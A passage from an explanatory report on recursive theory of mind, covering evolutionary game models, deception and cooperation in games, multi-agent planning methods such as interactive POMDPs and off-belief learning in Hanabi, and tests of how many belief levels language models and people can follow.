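The result for hide-and-seek can be consistent with the shrinking gains in rock-paper-scissors because Devaine and his co-authors gave depth no biological penalty. Without one, even a tiny advantage is enough for a type to take over eventually. If each extra order carried a modest penalty, a population would probably stop getting deeper once the gains became small.

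Selection can also preserve a mixture that is bad for the group. Suppose, in a simple game of this kind, that some players are flexible and others stubborn. Two flexible players take turns and average 1.5 each. A flexible player gives way to a stubborn one, and they earn 1 and 2. Two stubborn players earn nothing. When two thirds of the population are flexible, both kinds average 4/3, so neither spreads. A population of flexible players would earn 1.5 each, but a stubborn newcomer would earn 2 there and multiply. (These payoffs are an illustration and do not come from Devaine and his co-authors, whose agents differed in depth.)

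Other models give different answers because they start from different games. Franke and Galeazzi had level-k players meet in randomly generated games. Players at each level kept an advantage over those one level below, but level-0 players could sometimes invade a population of only high-level reasoners. *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) includes a study by Lenaerts and co-authors in which theory of mind emerges together with optimistic beliefs, in a game where rewards grow step by step. Backward induction can end such a game at the first move, so players who are too optimistic about each other may both end up with more.

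Robalino and Robson (2016), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, asked why attributing even one mental state to others would be useful. In their model, new outcomes keep appearing, so players keep facing games they have never seen. Some players learn what to do in each game separately, while others learn what their opponents want and apply it to new games. The second group does clearly better, even if their ability has a small drawback.

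A player who learns game by game soon falls behind one who learns the opponent's preferences, because the number of possible games grows much faster than the number of preferences. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and each game has four end points. There are then 10⁴, or 10,000, possible games, but an opponent's whole ranking of the outcomes consists of only 45 comparisons between pairs. An eleventh outcome adds 4,641 games and only ten comparisons.

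This is a strong argument for level 1, and it agrees with the finding that mind-reading helps most when negotiations keep changing. We can infer much less from it about deeper levels, because knowing what opponents want is different from knowing what they believe about one another's beliefs. We can't tell from any of these models how much depth human evolution favoured, since nobody knows how often our ancestors played each kind of game or what disadvantages an extra level brought them.

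### Mind-reading scores and social life

If depth helped people cooperate, those who can follow more levels might have more friends or be more cooperative. Stiller and Dunbar (2007) found that scores for perspective-taking and memory predicted the size of people's social networks. Paal and Bereczkei (2007) found that people with higher mind-reading scores also scored higher for cooperativeness. Powell and colleagues (2012) scanned the brains of 40 adults and found that those with a larger orbital prefrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes, tended to have larger networks. Mind-reading scores statistically accounted for the link.

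These studies relied largely on the flawed Imposing Memory Task or stories like it. A high score on these tasks may partly reflect a good memory, which could also help people keep up with many friends.

The samples are small too. With 40 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.31 to differ reliably from zero, and an observed correlation of 0.4 could reflect a true value from 0.1 to 0.63. Even a reliable correlation would not show which causes which, since people with many friends get more practice at working out who knows what. The results fit the idea that deep mind-reading supports a rich social life, but they are weak evidence for it.

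### Deceiving a shallower partner

The mind-reading that helps a negotiator make her goal clear can also help her hide it. In Colored Trails, an order-1 agent infers its partner's goal from the partner's offer. It rules out every location for which the offer would not raise the partner's score, and gives less weight to locations for which a better offer was available. An agent that understands this inference could make an offer that suggests the wrong goal.

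Simple deception, like that of the child who lays false tracks, requires only level 1. Deceiving someone who is trying to read the deceiver's intentions requires level 2, because the deceiver has to consider what that person thinks he intends. Behaviour that looks like deception can require less, and de Weerd and colleagues cite models in which it results from learned associations. In the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Bob imitates tit-for-tat and then defects while Ann is still cooperating. Ann could have protected herself by expecting this, but both would then have defected a round sooner.

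Wariness can also hurt a player. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy* simulated players with different depths of mind-reading in a simple game. When the players' depths suited each other, deeper mind-reading produced both successful deception and reasonable scepticism. But a player who attributed too much depth to a partner came to believe the partner was trying to trick him, and lost money by acting on that belief. This happened only if he thought the partner's actions were deliberate.

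The possibility of deception can block cooperation between honest players. In the version of the Stag Hunt that Landes and colleagues used, two stag hunters earn 10 each, while a hare hunter earns 8 if the partner hunts stag and 6 otherwise. A player who plans to hunt hare therefore gains 2 by getting the partner to hunt stag. Suppose Ann honestly says "stag". If Bob believes her, they both earn 10. If he considers why she might want him to believe her, he realises that she would say "stag" whatever she planned. He then learns nothing from her message, and he hunts hare unless he already thought she was more than 75 per cent likely to hunt stag. If she anticipates his reasoning, she hunts hare too, and they earn 6 each. The economist Robert Aumann made this argument in 1990 about a game with the same structure.

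It doesn't apply to the Stag Hunt used elsewhere in this report, where a hare hunter earns zero whatever the partner does and so has no reason to lie. The harm from suspicion therefore depends on the payoffs as well as on how deeply the players reason.

### Thinking twice about a cooperative habit

Deeper mind-reading might also harm cooperation simply because it takes thought. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) proposed in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* that people develop cooperative habits in daily life, where cooperation usually benefits them, and that reflection can override these habits. They tested this with a game in which four people each decide how much money to put into a common pot. The experimenters double the pot and divide it equally, so each dollar contributed brings the group two dollars but returns only 50 cents to the giver. People who had to decide within ten seconds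 contributed more than people who had to wait at least ten seconds.

Bouwmeester and co-authors (2017) combined 21 new runs of this experiment from different laboratories. The table shows how much more the hurried group contributed, in percentage points.

| People included | Original experiment | 21 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who kept to the time limit | 15.3 | 10.4 |
| Everyone assigned to either group | 8.6 | −0.4 |

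In the new runs, about two thirds of the hurried group missed the deadline, while fewer than one in ten of the delayed group answered too soon. Excluding these people makes the two groups less comparable. Suppose that a third of people are naturally quick and contribute 60 per cent, that the rest are slow and contribute 50 per cent, and that time pressure changes nothing. If the slow people miss the deadline and researchers exclude them, the hurried group averages 60 per cent. The delayed group, which still contains both kinds, averages 53 per cent. The exclusions alone create this difference, which looks like an effect of time pressure.

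Bouwmeester and co-authors concluded that their results were consistent with this kind of selection and with no causal effect of time pressure. So many people missed the deadline that the experiment was a weak test of how haste affects those who meet it, but the results remove the best reason for thinking that reflection made people selfish here. Even a clear effect would have been little evidence about mind-reading, because the selfish choice pays more whatever the others do, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

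## How can an artificial agent model others who are modelling it?

The simulated agents that played rock-paper-scissors each had a fixed order, so their modelling of one another always ended. Without such a limit, it may not. Suppose Ann and Bob are programs that can read each other's code, and each tries to find its best response by running the other first. Ann runs Bob, who runs Ann, who runs Bob, and neither ever makes a move. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that this method works well if the other program finishes by itself, but fails when both programs use it.

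Researchers have found several ways to end the nesting.

| Way of ending the nesting | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at a fixed depth | Each level multiplies the number of models | The other agent reasons further |
| Reason from what everyone can see | The agents must share a method in advance | The partner is a stranger |
| Treat past actions as if a known, simple policy had produced them | The agent misses some of what its partner means | Both must move at once, or the partner relies on unfamiliar conventions |
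| Find beliefs about each other that are already consistent | No real computer can finish the calculation | Several sets of beliefs are consistent |
| Watch simulations of the same encounter | The agents must let a device copy and run them | An agent can tell that it is not in a simulation |

### Stopping at a fixed depth

In a standard puzzle, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. A player gains 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. The player can also give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. If Ann thinks there is a probability b that the tiger is on the left, she expects 10b − 100(1 − b) points from opening the right-hand door. If she looks only one round ahead, opening that door is better than listening when b is above 0.9. One growl from the left isn't enough,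 but two raise b to about 0.97.

AI researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent can't see the state of the world, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states, updates them after each observation and uses them to choose its actions.

Now suppose Bob is playing too, and the tiger moves behind a random door whenever either player opens one. An ordinary POMDP can include Bob only as noise. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) proposed the interactive POMDP, in which Ann has beliefs about both the tiger and Bob.

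Let S be the set of possible states of the world. A level 0 belief is a probability distribution over S. A level 0 model of Bob consists of a level 0 belief and everything else that determines his choices, such as his payoffs and how well he hears. (It can also be a simple rule of behaviour with no beliefs.) At level l, Ann's belief is a probability distribution over

IS(l) = S × M(l − 1)

where M(l − 1) contains all the models of Bob up to level l − 1. These levels match the levels of mind-reading, and the models with beliefs are Harsanyi's types with the nesting cut short.

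Suppose Ann takes action x and then observes o. Her new probability that the world is in state s′ and that model m′ describes Bob is

b′(s′, m′) = β Σ b(s, m) × P(y | m) × P(s′ | s, x, y) × P(o | s′, x, y) × P(m′ | m, s′, x, y)

The sum runs over every earlier state s, every earlier model m and every action y that Bob might have taken. The terms after Ann's old belief b(s, m) give the probability that Bob, as described by m, would take action y, that the world would then change to s′, and that Ann would observe o. The last term accounts for what Bob might have observed and how it would have changed his beliefs. The constant β makes the probabilities add up to 1.

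Suppose both players start with no idea where the tiger is, and both listen. If Ann hears a growl from the left, these are her new beliefs.

| | Bob heard left | Bob heard right |
|---|---|---|
| **Tiger on the left** | 72.25% | 12.75% |
| **Tiger on the right** | 2.25% | 12.75% |

She is 85 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left and 74.5 per cent sure that Bob thinks so too.

This matters once Bob starts opening doors. Suppose he ignores Ann and opens a door as soon as he has heard two growls from the same side. After two rounds of listening, there is a 74.5 per cent chance that he will open one in round 3. Ann has heard two growls from the left, listens again in round 3 and hears a third. If she ignored Bob, she would be 99.5 per cent sure that the tiger was on the left and would expect 9.4 points from opening the right door. At level 1, she realises that Bob has probably just made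 the tiger move, so she is only 90 per cent sure and expects to lose 0.7 points. (The original game also has creaking doors, which give her some evidence of what Bob did.)

After two rounds, Ann has to consider three possible Bobs: one who heard two growls from the left, one who heard two from the right, and one who heard one from each. To predict what each Bob would do, she has to solve his decision problem. If each Bob also considers three possible Anns, she has nine more problems to solve at level 2, and 27 more at level 3. With M models at each level, the work of reasoning to level l grows roughly in proportion to Mˡ, so ten models at each level would mean about 100,000 problems at level 5.

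Looking further ahead also takes a lot of computation. With creaks included, a player has three actions and can hear six combinations of sounds, which allows 2,187 different plans for two rounds and about 3 × 10²⁰ for three. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) explains that nesting worsens two problems that ordinary POMDPs already have, the large number of possible states and the large number of possible plans. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the first problem by tracking only a sample of the possible beliefs at each level, but it does not reduce the number of plans.

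An agent that stops at any fixed level of nesting may fail to predict an opponent who goes further, as Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge. A computer can only approximate beliefs with infinite nesting, so removing the limit doesn't solve the problem. In the simple games described earlier, an agent that stopped at level 2 would lose little, since simulated opponents gained almost nothing from going beyond that level.

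### Reasoning from what everyone can see

Agents designed together can often avoid nested beliefs. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and the team has to play each colour in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or uses a shared token to give a hint, which points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. The team loses the game after three wrong plays, and a perfect score is 25.

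The agents calculate a public belief, which is the probability of each possible deal given only what both players can see. Because both agents use the same information and method, they get the same answer without having to model each other.

An agent that acted only on public information would waste what it can see in its partner's hand. So before each turn, both agents work out the same plan for the player who is about to move. The plan specifies an action for every hand that she might be looking at. She looks up the hand she actually sees and takes the action listed. Her partner then rules out every hand for which the plan lists a different action. If u is her action and h is a possible hand, then

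P(h | u) is proportional to P(h) if plan(h) = u, and is 0 otherwise.

Suppose it is the first turn, and Ann sees that Bob's newest card is a blue 1 and that one of his other cards is red. Only 1s are playable at the start, and 15 of the 50 cards are 1s, so under the public belief his newest card has a 30 per cent chance of being playable. Ann hints "red". From the literal meaning of the hint, Bob learns that his newest card is not red. Of the 40 cards it could still be, 12 are 1s, so the chance is still 30 per cent. But suppose the plan was for Ann to hint red if his newest card was playable and to do something else if it wasn't. Bob can then rule out every hand in which his newest card is unplayable, so he plays it.

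The agents developed a convention like this through training. After a red or yellow hint, the partner's next move was to play its newest card more than 80 per cent of the time. The agents averaged 24.17 points and got a perfect score in almost 60 per cent of games. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent of the information came from conventions, and the rest from the literal hints and from counting cards.

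There are about 6 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands at the start of a game, so the agents have to approximate. They track the probabilities for each card separately and estimate the effect of each action from thousands of sampled hands. The main limitation is that both agents must share a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a random seed before the game begins. An agent without the shared policy would learn from Ann's hint only that one card is red.

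### Reading less into a stranger's actions

Agents usually learn Hanabi by self-play, in which copies of an agent train with each other. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reports that one group of self-play agents averaged 24.0 points with copies of themselves but only 2.5 with agents from separate training runs. Each run had produced its own arbitrary conventions. *The Convention Gap* (2026) also states that such conventions often fail with independently trained partners.

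Hu and colleagues developed a training method that limits how much an agent reads into its partner's past actions. It starts with a simple policy, π₀, and trains a new one, π₁. The new agent chooses its best action on the assumption that π₀ produced all past actions but that everyone will follow π₁ from now on. If h is what an agent has seen so far and w is a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards, then the value of continuing with π₁ is

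V(h) = Σ P(w | h, π₀) × V(w, π₁)

If π₀ chooses actions at random, a past hint of "red" means only that certain cards are red. The trained agent can still give useful hints because it expects its partner to use their literal content sensibly.

A small game illustrates the advantage. Ann can see whether the pet behind a barrier is a cat or a dog. She can signal with a light at no loss of points, give up 5 points to remove the barrier, or end the game and take 1 point. If she doesn't end it, Bob can either name the pet, which scores 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or take half a point. They share the total.

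| How the agents trained | What Ann does | Score with a partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Uses the light as a code | 10 if their codes match, −10 if they don't |
| Best response to a random partner | Ends the game | 1 |
| Off-belief learning | Removes the barrier | 5 |

With off-belief learning, Bob ignores the light, so signalling with it would earn only half a point. Removing the barrier lets him see the pet and name it, which leaves 5 points after the deduction for removing it. An agent trained to expect a random partner doesn't learn to remove the barrier, because it can't rely on Bob to use what he sees.

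The process can be repeated with π₁ in place of π₀, and so on. The numbers in OBL-1, OBL-2 and later agents count these rounds of training, not levels of mind-reading. OBL-1 takes hints literally, while OBL-2 assumes the player giving them chooses useful ones.

| Agents in two-player Hanabi | Average with a copy of itself | With another training run | With an imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
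| Other-Play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| OBL-1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 13.6 |
| OBL-2 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 16.0 |
| OBL-4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 16.8 |

(Other-Play is an earlier method that prevents codes based on interchangeable labels, such as which colour means "play".)

The scores with other training runs are high because, in theory, off-belief learning has only one solution for a given π₀. Two designers who use it separately should therefore end up with nearly the same agent. This guarantee applies only when players take turns. In the Stag Hunt, both players choose at once, so there are no past actions to interpret. The method is then the same as self-play and could settle on either equilibrium. The lower scores in the last column suggest that a common method for training agents doesn't prepare them well for human conventions, although the partner in that column was a program trained on people's games.

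Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured the difference more directly. For each card played, they calculated how likely it was to fail given the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, then compared these predictions with how often the plays actually failed. Plays failed less often than predicted by 1.6 percentage points for OBL-1, 21.7 points for OBL-5 and 26.2 points for people who played on a public website.

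OBL-5 averaged 24.2 points a game and the people averaged 18.5, so a bigger gap does not mean better play. A gap can also arise because partners give hints about playable cards. But the details suggest that more training of the same kind will not turn the agents' conventions into human ones. In the situations where agents did about as well as people, the human results were not reliably closer to OBL-5's than to OBL-2's. Most of the remaining difference came from hints about one card that indirectly signal to a player to play another. When people played a card just after a colour hint about a different one, their gap was 61 points, compared with 14 for OBL-5. These players belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so they may have learned this trick from each other instead of working it out through deeper reasoning.

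### Learning about a partner during play

Off-belief learning produces a fixed policy, so the agent cannot adjust to its partner during a game. More recent agents try to adjust. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a neural network to infer an unfamiliar partner's intentions from its behaviour. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the network might estimate the probability that the partner intends to pick up an onion. This is level 1 mind-reading, and the network can infer only the intentions on a fixed list chosen by its designers.

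The agents in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) keep separate models of their own beliefs and their partners' beliefs, and search recursively through everyone's possible plans. They avoided collisions and duplicated less work than agents without theory of mind, and they inferred others' beliefs from behaviour alone. In *ToM2Vec* (2026), a language model predicts its partner's likely reasoning as numerical codes, then uses the prediction to choose its own action. It trains only with copies of the same base model, but the researchers also tested it with partners from other model families, including a much stronger one.

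An agent can seem to understand its partner when it is only projecting its own preferences, so tests with different partners are important. *Mind or Message?* (2026) had agents read a transcript and infer what mattered most to the other side, changing only the reader's priorities between tests. Readers were right 66.6 per cent of the time when their priorities matched the partner's, and 51.6 per cent when the priorities were reversed. An agent that does well with copies of itself may therefore have learned very little about reading other minds.

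### Finding beliefs that are already consistent

All these methods limit what an agent considers. A more ambitious approach lets agents consider almost anything, including agents as capable as themselves, and looks for consistent beliefs they can hold about each other.

In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer studied repeated games in which each player starts with probabilities for the others' possible strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and always plays a best response. They showed that if each player initially gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, the players learn to predict each other and end up close to a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call that small probability a grain of truth.

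Modelling other players is difficult because their actual strategies are best responses to their own beliefs. The set of strategies that players consider therefore has to include best responses to beliefs about that same set. Wyeth and colleagues describe a set that meets this requirement in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in it cooperates until a given round and defects from then on, but switches to permanent defection earlier if anyone defects. If Ann thinks that Bob will probably first defect in round 10, her best response may be to first defect in round 9, and that strategy is also in the set. But the set is very narrow and excludes even tit-for-tat.

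*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that adding to the strategies an agent considers usually makes the problem worse. Suppose Ann's best response is not among the strategies Bob considers, so we add it to his list. That changes his beliefs and perhaps his best response, and the new one may not be on Ann's list. If we add it there, her best response may change again, and so on without end.

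The solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Fallenstein and co-authors introduced in 2015. A program can ask the oracle whether a given program will output "heads" with probability above p, even if the given program also consults the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output "heads", and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output "tails", making the answer wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs "heads" exactly half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random at that probability. The same reasoning applies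 to a game in which Ann and Bob each show a coin, and Ann wins if the coins match while Bob wins if they differ. If each queries the oracle about the other, the only consistent result is that both show heads half the time, which is the game's equilibrium.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, considered Bayesian agents whose beliefs cover every environment that a program with access to an oracle could produce. They proved that such an agent's best policy can itself be computed with the same oracle, so the environments it considers include ones containing other agents of equal power. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, say that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and provide the missing proof. They also show that agents can converge to near-equilibrium play without knowing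 the game in advance if they sometimes pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by its probability, and act on it.

No one can build such an agent exactly. A computer can approximate the oracle's answers more and more closely, but it can't calculate how close it is. The oracle also doesn't solve the problem of choosing an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, suppose each hunter asks whether the other will hunt stag with a probability above 6/11. The oracle can consistently answer yes to both or no to both. The hunters coordinate only because they consult the same oracle, much as the Hanabi agents coordinate by sharing a plan.

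Meulemans and colleagues extend this approach to agents that predict their own actions and everyone else's. They prove that a prediction method exists that agents can use to reason consistently about worlds containing other agents that use it. They also prove that agents with a grain of truth converge to approximately what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to itself. These beliefs could be wrong, and convergence to an equilibrium based on the agents' true similarities requires further conditions. Meulemans and colleagues say their agents achieve "infinite-order theory of mind", which here means that the predictions are mutually consistent, not that an agent works through infinitely many levels.

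An agent's choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma can depend on how similar it thinks the other player is. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will make the same choice as her with probability s. With the payoffs used earlier, she expects 1.5s − 0.5 if she cooperates and 1.5 − 1.5s if she defects, so cooperating looks better if s is above 2/3. This reasoning treats her choice as evidence about his. Many decision theorists reject it because her choice doesn't cause his, and whatever he does, she would earn half a point more by defecting.

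### Watching a simulation together

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a way for agents to cooperate that doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. A device copies both agents, runs the copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma and shows the result to the real agents before they choose.

With only a single simulation, agents who had watched it would know that they were real and that nobody could respond to their choices, so they would defect. The recursive version gives the simulated agents their own simulation device, and the agents in that simulation another. To prevent an endless chain, the device has a 1 per cent chance of not running each time it is used. The innermost pair sees no simulation and chooses first. The pair above watches them and chooses next, and so on up to the real pair, whose choices alone determine the payoffs.

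Simulated and real agents can't tell which they are, so if the device refuses to simulate 1 per cent of the time, an agent asked to choose has a 1 per cent chance of being real. Suppose everyone cooperates unless they have seen a defection. If Ann is real, she gains half a point by defecting. If she is in a simulation, the pair above will see her defect and defect too, as will every later pair, and the real Ann will lose a point. If each attempt to simulate succeeds with probability p, she should cooperate as long as 0.5(1 − p) is no more than p, which means p is at least 1/3. With these payoffs, a device that succeeded half the time would therefore be enough, and it would run one simulation on average instead of 99.

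Kovarik and colleagues prove that the device makes any game strategically equivalent to a repeated game in which each round is followed by another with probability p. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. Results about repeated games therefore apply here. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so are unfair arrangements in which one agent must accept being exploited every tenth round. Kovarik and colleagues expect agents to agree to use the device only if everyone gains, but to judge that, the agents would first have to know which equilibrium they would play.

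The agents don't need nested beliefs for this, because the device carries out the recursion and they only have to respond to what they see on the screen. Programs can also simulate each other separately, as Ann and Bob tried to do at the start. In a method Oesterheld proposed in 2019, each program usually simulates the other and copies its choice, but has a small chance of cooperating without simulating. That also ends the regress, though it can support fewer cooperative outcomes than joint simulation.

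Joint simulation fails if an agent can find out that it is real, which even a known limit on the number of simulations would allow. If the device could run at most ten, an agent who had watched ten would know that it was real and defect. By backward induction, every pair that had watched fewer would defect too.

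## How many levels can language models handle?

A large language model learns to predict what comes next in text, and nobody decides in advance how many levels of mind-reading it will follow. Researchers have to test this as they do with people, by asking nested questions about stories and watching how the model plays games. On strict level 4 questions, four recent models averaged 20 per cent when they answered straight away and about 60 per cent when they could reason at length before answering. In games, some models respond correctly to opponents that reason at much deeper levels, provided they are told the opponent's level.

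### A claim of adult-level performance

GPT-3 matched students up to level 4, but on questions that can be answered by following only part of the chain. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, published in January 2026, makes a stronger claim for later models. Street and colleagues wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with ten true-or-false statements about the characters' thoughts and ten about facts. They tested GPT-4 and four other models between February 2023 and January 2024, so the models were already old when the paper appeared.

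People judged 90.4 per cent of the statements about thoughts correctly, GPT-4 88.6 per cent and Google's Flan-PaLM 84.3 per cent. The other three models did much worse, and one, LaMDA, answered "true" to every statement. At the sixth order, which is nominally level 5, GPT-4 scored 92.9 per cent and people 82.1 per cent. The researchers say that GPT-4 exceeded adult performance there, but the gap is six judgements out of 56 and was not statistically significant in their own test. At the fifth order, people did significantly better than GPT-4 (98.2 against 82.1 per cent).

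The human score was also based on majority answers. Each of 29,259 people judged one statement, and the researchers took the most common answer to each statement as the human one. If 60 per cent of the people judging each statement were right, the human score would be 100 per cent. The typical adult may therefore have done worse than the published figure, which would make GPT-4's score more impressive. Whether that score shows that GPT-4 can handle several levels of mind-reading depends on what the statements required.

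### Counting events instead of verbs

You and colleagues measure this with effective order, the number of distinct events in a story that settle the successive layers of a nested question. Take the question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" We can cut it short after each name, which gives four chains: what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. For each chain, we look for the latest event that settles the answer. If sⱼ is the event that settles the first j layers of a question with k layers, then the effective order is

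r = |{s₁, …, sₖ}| ≤ k

which means that we count each event once, however many layers it settles.

Suppose all four people watch the cake go into the fridge and see one another watching. This one event determines the belief at every layer, so r is 1. A reader can answer "the fridge" without tracking each person's beliefs separately.

Now suppose they leave one by one, and nobody who leaves hears about later moves. All four put the cake in the cupboard, and Dan goes home. The other three move it to the fridge, and Carol goes home. Amy and Ben move it to the oven, Ben goes home, and Amy puts it in a basket. The question is the same, but r is now 4.

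| Part of the question | Event that settles it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amy thinks | Amy moves the cake alone | Basket |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks | Amy and Ben move it | Oven |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks | Amy, Ben and Carol move it | Fridge |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks | All four put it away | Cupboard |

A question has full effective order when r equals k, as it does here, but a reader still may not have to follow the whole chain. Dan himself thinks the cake is in the cupboard, so someone who considers only Dan's belief will also answer correctly. If Dan had secretly watched through the window while Amy and Ben used the oven, that shortcut would fail, and the right answer would still be the cupboard. You and colleagues treat such coinciding answers as a separate problem that a test also has to control.

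A question can also be hard when its effective order is below its level. The last three layers of the Garden story's level 5 question all depend on Peter putting his drawing in the box in front of his family, so its effective order is only 3. Most people still got it wrong without help.

You and colleagues applied their measure to the deepest questions in three tests that AI researchers use.

| Test | Nominal level | Average effective order | Questions with full effective order |
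|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 level 4 questions need four distinct events, and 89 need one or two. Just over half of the missing layers came from adding a character who had seen the same event as another. For a third of them, the characters had seen different things, but nothing that mattered to the question changed in between. For the rest, the story stated what somebody thought. In 85 per cent of the level 4 questions, the right answer was also either the object's real location or the answer to a shorter chain. Hi-ToM contains each question twice, with different instructions, and a more basic fault is that the two copies have different official answers for 55 of the level 4 questions.

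Street and colleagues' statements did no better. Their average effective order was 1.00 at the second published order, then 1.07, 1.50, 1.50 and 2.00 at the sixth. Even by counting verbs, You and colleagues put the top two orders at level 3 or 4, because some statements list several thoughts side by side. (They used a language model to decide which event settled each layer, so these figures are less certain than those in the table.)

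This may help to explain the odd finding that people did better at the fifth order than at the fourth. Street and colleagues suggest that a new mental process may begin to work at that depth. But if the statements at both orders depend on about the same number of events, there was little reason to expect people to do worse at the fifth.

### A test with a separate event for every layer

You and colleagues built their own test, HopToM, by deciding who sees what before writing any story. They made ten plots, gave each ten sets of names and places, and wrote every version as both prose and dialogue. Each of the 200 texts has one question at each level from 1 to 5, and every question has full effective order. In September 2026 they had four models type their answers without extended thinking, the option that lets a model reason at length before it replies.

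| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| **Average** | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |

Scores drop most between levels 1 and 2, where the questions first involve a belief about another belief. Two of the models score slightly higher at level 5, which may be a side effect of the plots. The event that determines the deepest layer of belief happens early in the story, so a model that names an early location may be right by luck. All the questions at each level come from ten plots, so differences of a few points mean little.

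The answer format can matter more than the level. You and colleagues repeated the prose stories with seven answer options per question, including "I don't know". On the questions with full effective order, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 35 to 89 per cent correct, while GPT-6 Sol stayed at about 55 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at about 33. Options can give hints and let a model eliminate answers, although the wrong ones often included the object's real location or the answer to a shorter chain. Claude's scores in the table are therefore a poor guide to the most it can do.

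To see why models fail, the researchers examined two whose internal workings are open to inspection, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. Many of the models' wrong answers would have been right for a shorter chain. At level 4, this was true of 75 per cent of Gemma's errors and 50 per cent of Qwen's. The researchers then blocked each model's access to one paragraph at a time and measured how much less likely its answer became. When a model had given a shorter chain's answer, blocking the paragraph that settled the shorter chain usually had the largest effect (in 81 per cent of cases for Gemma and 90 per cent for Qwen), while blocking the paragraph that settled the full question made almost no difference. Both models gave partial-chain answers, much as people do. On questions above level 1 where no such shortcut led to the right answer, each model answered only 10 per cent correctly.

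### Time to think and a separate solver

Models did much better when they could write out their reasoning, and better still when an ordinary program followed the chain for them.

| How the four models answered | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| Step by step, after an instruction to reason that way | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| With extended thinking | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| By writing records for a solver | 70.3% | 81.0% |
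| By writing records with extended thinking | 83.2% | 85.8% |

(The step-by-step and solver figures cover only the prose stories, so they are not perfectly comparable with the first row.)

In the solver method, HopTrace, the model reads the story once and turns it into a list of records. Each record states what changed, who saw it, who knew that they saw it, and whose belief changed as a result. A program then takes each layer of the question in turn and searches the whole list for the latest record that settles it. When the researchers supplied correct records for a sample of 90 questions, the program answered all of them correctly. With the models' own records it got 73 per cent, so the errors came from how the models had read the stories.

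The program supplies the depth in this method and could follow fifty layers as easily as five. The scores in the extended-thinking row better measure the models themselves, and they are three times as high as the direct scores that You and colleagues put first.

### The same questions for people

You et al. also tested 20 adults from a Chinese online survey panel on three of the stories. The participants typed their answers and could not reread the text. They got 33.3 per cent right overall, compared with 40.7 per cent for the four models answering directly. By level, their scores were 58, 32, 58, 7 and 12 per cent. They still rated their confidence at 3.8 out of 5 on average.

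This comparison does not show that models are better than people at recursive mind-reading. The models had the text in front of them, and they answered questions on ten plots instead of three. People gave only 60 answers at level 4, and four were right. They also did much worse at level 2 than at level 3, so their scores must have depended on the particular questions as well as the depth. In the earlier strict test, people could reread the text and did much better with help, but that test used different stories.

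People and models both fail most strict questions at levels 4 and 5 when they answer quickly, and both improve a great deal when they have time and a method.

### Games in which every depth has its own move

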